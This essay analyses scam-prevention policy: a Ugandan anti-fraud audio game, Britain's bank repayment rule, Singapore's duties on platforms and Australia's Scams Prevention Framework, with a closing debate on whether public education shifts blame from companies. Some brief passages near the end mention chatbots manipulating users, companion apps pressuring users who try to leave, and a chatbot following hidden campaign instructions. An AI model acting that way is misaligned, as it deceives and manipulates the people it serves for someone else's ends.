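Running the program would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies waived their charges, or $789,000 at commercial rates. The projected savings are at least 117 times the first figure and 4.4 times the second.

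The savings could be larger. The survey covered losses in the past six months, but the projection uses the 1.4-point reduction as the effect for a whole year. If the game protected people equally well all year, it would prevent about twice as many frauds. The average loss is also uncertain. IPA earlier estimated 14,000 fewer victims and $546,000 in savings per million users, or $39 per fraud.

The assumption about participation is probably too optimistic. People in the trial already used the information line that carried the game. The researchers also planned weekly text messages encouraging them to play, according to the AEA RCT Registry, and paid them 27 cents for each of the two levels. Paying 8.3 million players at that rate would cost $4.5 million, as much as the program could save on the most generous estimate. Neither cost figure can include these payments, because even the higher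 one is less than 10 cents per player. Players would keep the money, but someone would still have to provide it, and nobody knows how many people would finish the game without being paid.

### From 20% to 1%

Suppose a course reduces participants' losses to scams by 20%. If one person in ten takes it, and these people are typical of the population, national losses fall by 2%. If half of the effect fades before scammers contact them, national losses fall by 1%.

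Reaching one in ten people would be a good result for many voluntary programs. In March 2026, Singapore began a six-month pilot in which automated calls imitate scammers posing as government officials. With only days left, about 5,000 people had taken part, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of the population.

A 1% reduction can still be worth paying for. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint center in 2025, 1% of which is $209 million. If a tenth of American adults took the course, roughly 27 million people, the savings would cover a cost of up to about $8 each. If the course reduced only AI-related fraud by 1%, it would save $9 million, or 33 cents per participant. A short online video can cost less than that per person, but an hour with a teacher would cost more.

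The average loss can be misleading because a few victims lose most of the money. In Singapore, the median loss per case was S$1,350 in the first half of 2026, while the average was about S$24,400. If a course prevented a fifth of the cases involving less than S$5,000 and none of the larger ones, the number of cases would fall by 14%, but total losses by less than 1.5%. Uganda's 20% fall in victims may therefore be a poor guide to the money saved where a few very large frauds account for most of the losses.

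### Who misses out

The formula is also inaccurate if people who don't take part have more to lose than those who do. Older people made up 14.4% of scam victims in Singapore but accounted for about a quarter of the money lost, an average of S$42,347 each. Australians aged 65 and over are 17.1% of the population but account for 26.5% of the losses reported to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. A program that spreads mainly through workplaces and schools would miss most older people.

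Isolated people are hard to reach through libraries or community groups, and they may have nobody to ask about a suspicious request. The OECD also cites research suggesting that money worries take up attention people need to notice a scam. People with low financial skills, cognitive decline or material hardship were more likely to report that someone had compromised their accounts. The Ugandan game suited poor users better than most courses do because it didn't require a smartphone or the ability to read. A calculation in dollars undervalues programs like it, because $22 matters more to a market trader than to an investor.

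Overconfident people have little reason to sign up. GASA's *What Really Works in Preventing Fraud Against Older Adults* describes a survey of 17,460 adults in 13 Asian markets, in which 66% were confident that they could recognise scams. Of those who had encountered a scam, 62% had interacted with the scammer. This suggests that many people who need a course don't think they need one. It doesn't show that confidence is dangerous, because the confident people may not be the ones who interacted with scammers, and only 9% suffered a financial loss. A course can also add to overconfidence, as in Nigeria, where lessons made people more confident but no more accurate.

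The same GASA article describes a study that surveyed more than 300 fraud professionals about what works for older adults. They rated mass campaigns poorly and preferred call blocking, one-to-one training and, above all, trained bank staff who step in during a fraud. These are opinions rather than trial results. Still, bank staff and call blocking can protect people who would never enrol in a course. One-to-one training would cost far more per person than the Ugandan game.

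### How deceivers adapt

A scammer whose call fails can dial the next number. If half the frauds a program prevents happen to someone else instead, the program does half as much good as the formula implies. The Ugandan trial could not have detected this because its participants were a tiny share of the country's users, so most redirected calls would have gone to people outside the study. Training everyone would leave scammers with fewer easy targets but also give them a stronger reason to change their stories.

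Rules for companies have the same problem, and there are some data on it. In September 2025, Singapore ordered Meta to act against Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior officials (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2025). Scams using the listed officials became less common, but scammers switched to impersonating people the order did not cover. In January 2026, Singapore issued a second order that includes facial recognition measures, according to the ministry's announcement of that order.

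In Australia, reports of scam text messages fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, while losses from scams that began online rose by 21%. The consumer organisation CHOICE, in *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply*, warns that criminals are moving to online channels that Australia's new law doesn't cover. Some scammers avoid electronic payments. In at least 131 cases in Singapore in 2025, they persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026).

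General advice may work better than a rule about one payment channel when scammers switch to another. Someone who checks every request for money with an independent source is as well protected when the scammer asks for gold as when the scammer asks for a bank transfer. A bank can block a transfer, but it may never find out that a customer handed over gold.

### Repaying victims in Britain

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to repay most people whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and the recipient's firms each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop the payment. Seers reported for Reuters that Britain was still the only country with such a broad requirement in 2026. A European Union regulation expected to take effect this year would require repayment when a scammer impersonates the victim's own bank. It would cover people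 fooled by a cloned voice of bank staff, but not people fooled by a fake investment platform.

The regulator's estimate that the British rule reduced losses by £73 million a year comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Average monthly losses were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Customers did not have to enrol or remember anything, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed. In the formula, the share of people who "complete the program" is therefore close to 100% for the payments the rule covers.

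It is hard to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no control group. Frontier Economics' best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size, and so had the most to lose, reduced it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. However, unusually bad figures tend to improve by themselves, and firms also had other reasons to fight fraud. In interviews, firms described the rule as an important reason for tightening their controls, and fraud might well have grown without it. The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, but the 21% is less reliable than a result from a randomized trial.

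The rule's costs and benefits are close. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for prevented scams that would not yet have shown up in the data. It subtracts £39 million for the rise between 2023 and 2025 in losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. The result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. This estimate is cautious because Frontier Economics attributes the entire rise in international fraud to the rule and puts no value on the distress that victims avoid.

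Banks' own figures look much worse, with reported losses rising by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. The figures differ mainly because Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens, while the banks' trade association counts it when a firm closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule.

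Timing does not explain everything, though. Investment losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, but other losses also rose by about 9%. Some of that increase is in international payments, and the banks compare 2025 with 2024, when firms had already begun to prepare for the rule. It is too early to know whether the rule has reduced investment fraud, the most costly kind of AI-related fraud.

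Repayment also helps people after a scam succeeds, which education can't do. Firms repaid 65% of all such losses, up from 54%. Over the first 18 months, they repaid 88% of losses within the rule's scope, or £316 million, according to PSR (2026). Some of the remaining losses went to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule doesn't cover.

People who expect repayment might take less care. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been careless. But three quarters of consumers had never heard of the rule, so it couldn't have made them less careful. The risk may grow as more people learn about the rule.

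UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), published by the banks' trade association, describes repayment as important but not enough to stop fraud, and calls for stronger duties on social media companies. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost of repayments, but their argument is reasonable because about 69% of cases and 30% of losses begin on online platforms, which don't have to contribute under the British rule. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the regulator plans a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes.

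### Duties on platforms, banks and phone companies

Singapore has gone furthest in regulating the companies that scammers use to reach people. It has ordered Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, and in August 2026 it tightened its codes of practice for messaging, social media and shopping services. The government has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that don't comply. A Shared Responsibility Framework also covers personal bank accounts, with liability passing from one party to the next (Chipeta 2026, *Payment Fraud Index*).

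Losses in Singapore fell from a record S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, losses were 17.9% lower than a year earlier, and cases were 14.4% lower. Cases that began on Facebook fell by 35.9%, as one would expect if the orders to Meta worked.

But the orders can't explain most of the improvement. Scam cases fell by 2,823 in total. Cases that began on Facebook fell by roughly 1,100, while cases that began with a phone call fell by 1,575. During the same period, Singapore limited the number of SIM cards per person, cut off 47,500 phone lines linked to scams and introduced caning for scammers. On Carousell, a shopping platform that also has special duties, cases rose by 17%, probably in part because of fake pre-orders for Pokémon cards.

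Public education is another possible explanation. In the first half of 2025, the share of scams in which victims made the transfer themselves fell from 86.1% to 78.8%, and the Singapore Police Force suggested greater public vigilance might partly explain this. A year later, the share had risen to 80.8%. Neither change is strong evidence about vigilance, because the share also depends on how common other scams are. The number of such transfers fell in both years, but blocking, policing and education could each have contributed. The simulated calls reached far too few people to have made a visible difference.

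Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Companies will face penalties of up to A$50 million, and victims will be able to sue. Under draft rules that Gilbert + Tobin (2026) summarise, victims would automatically get back verified losses below A$3,000.

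Yet Scamwatch's *Targeting scams report* shows that Australian losses had already fallen by about a third, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. They then rose by 7.8% in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. If the duties had begun in 2022, the government could easily have credited them with the whole decline. Some companies may have acted early because they expected regulation, but policing and voluntary measures, such as the bank alerts described earlier, are equally plausible causes.

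The effect of removing scam advertisements and websites is even harder to evaluate. In 2025, the National Anti-Scam Centre's referrals led to the removal of more than 7,500 scam web pages, and it referred 2,098 advertisements to Google. Like the number of views a campaign receives, these figures don't measure how much harm was prevented. Removing an advertisement may protect hundreds of people, or very few if the scammer replaces it within an hour.

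| Measure | Who it covers | Change in harm | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan audio game, projected nationally | 11.4 million users, if 73% complete it | 20% fewer victims | Participation without payment |
| British repayment rule | Customers making most domestic transfers | Losses 21% lower than in 2023 | No control group, and fraud may have moved abroad |
| Singapore's combined measures | Everyone who uses the regulated services | Losses 17.9% lower in a year | Many measures at once |
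| Australia's framework | Customers of banks, phone companies and platforms, from 2027 | None yet | Losses fell before it began |

The first two percentages are similar, but a government could achieve the British result without persuading anyone to take part. To match it with education, the government would need a course about as effective as the Ugandan one and a participation rate close to the trial's.

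None of these measures deals with manipulation by chatbots or overreliance on them. The formula doesn't help much there either, because nobody has a reliable figure for the average loss from a biased recommendation or a wrong answer. Rules would still reach more people than a program. If a law stopped companion apps from pressuring users who say goodbye, every user would benefit, including those who had never heard of the tactic. Overreliance is harder to regulate, because no law can make every answer correct.

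### Does education shift the blame?

Some critics think public education does harm even when the lessons are sound. Lauren Willis argued in *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (2008) that teaching people to protect themselves implies that those who lose money are at fault, which makes them feel ashamed and reduces public demand for regulation. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued more broadly in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022) that companies promote individual solutions to social problems to draw attention away from rules that would cost the companies money. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which encouraged people to calculate their personal carbon footprints.

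The best evidence for this effect comes from climate policy. In experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019), people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. A scam awareness campaign could have the same effect on support for making banks or platforms pay, but these experiments did not test that.

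Scam policy has some examples of the attitude Willis describes. The Singapore Police Force calls a discerning public "the first line of defence against scams" in an infographic. In a statement on the new framework, the Australian banks' association wants the rules to keep encouraging consumers to take sensible steps (ABA (2026)). That is reasonable advice, but banks would pay less if customers bore more of the responsibility. In Britain, an expectation of care can cost victims money. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it judged the customer careless, while other firms rejected none on those grounds.

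It is much harder to show that education delays regulation. In an OECD survey, 82 public authorities had run or joined awareness campaigns, while 45 had repayment rules, most of which probably don't cover payments that victims approve themselves. This gap is consistent with governments preferring cheap campaigns, but 70 of the authorities reported rules on how firms must verify customers' identities, so few governments can have relied on campaigns alone. Singapore runs campaigns and also imposes some of the strictest duties on companies.

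Australia has been slow to regulate. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, but most of its duties begin more than two years later. The Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction Australians robbed of 2.2 billion in 2025 by scam crime* complains that the law is sitting unused and argues that only greater investment by industry will reduce losses. Nothing suggests that public education caused the delay. Lobbying, or the work of writing detailed rules for three industries, could equally have caused it.

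Defenders of education reply that informed people demand more from companies and regulators. In the Ugandan trial, 24.7% of the training group made a formal complaint of any kind, compared with 18.7% of the control group, and 35.6% reported a fraud attempt, compared with 23.2%. Bird and Mazer interpret the extra complaints as greater willingness to speak up, which makes sense because fewer people in the training group had lost money.

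Bird and Mazer expect a national program to generate about 114,000 more fraud complaints a year, which seems high. They measured an increase of 0.36 percentage points in the regulator's records, which would mean about 41,000 more complaints among 11.4 million users. The difference could be explained if the records covered much less than a year or if many people complained more than once. In either case, the extra complaints would help only if the regulator had enough staff to follow them up.

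Complaints are also different from support for stricter laws. The nearest evidence on such support comes from the British experiment in which people who learned of a chatbot's hidden instructions favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But those people had just discovered that a particular organisation was trying to manipulate them. A general lesson about being careful might leave people thinking that they alone are responsible for their safety.

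There is little evidence that education either weakens or strengthens support for regulation in this field. Governments can reduce the risk of weakening it by being honest about what a campaign will achieve. In the climate experiments, support for the tax recovered when the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would do and made the tax seem less costly. A minister launching an anti-scam campaign could likewise say that it may prevent 1% or 2% of losses and that companies will have to prevent most of the rest.

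The campaign could also teach people to use existing rules. Only about half of British victims ask for their money back. The campaign could tell the other half in one sentence that they may be entitled to a refund, and they would need to remember this only after the scam, when nobody is pressuring them.
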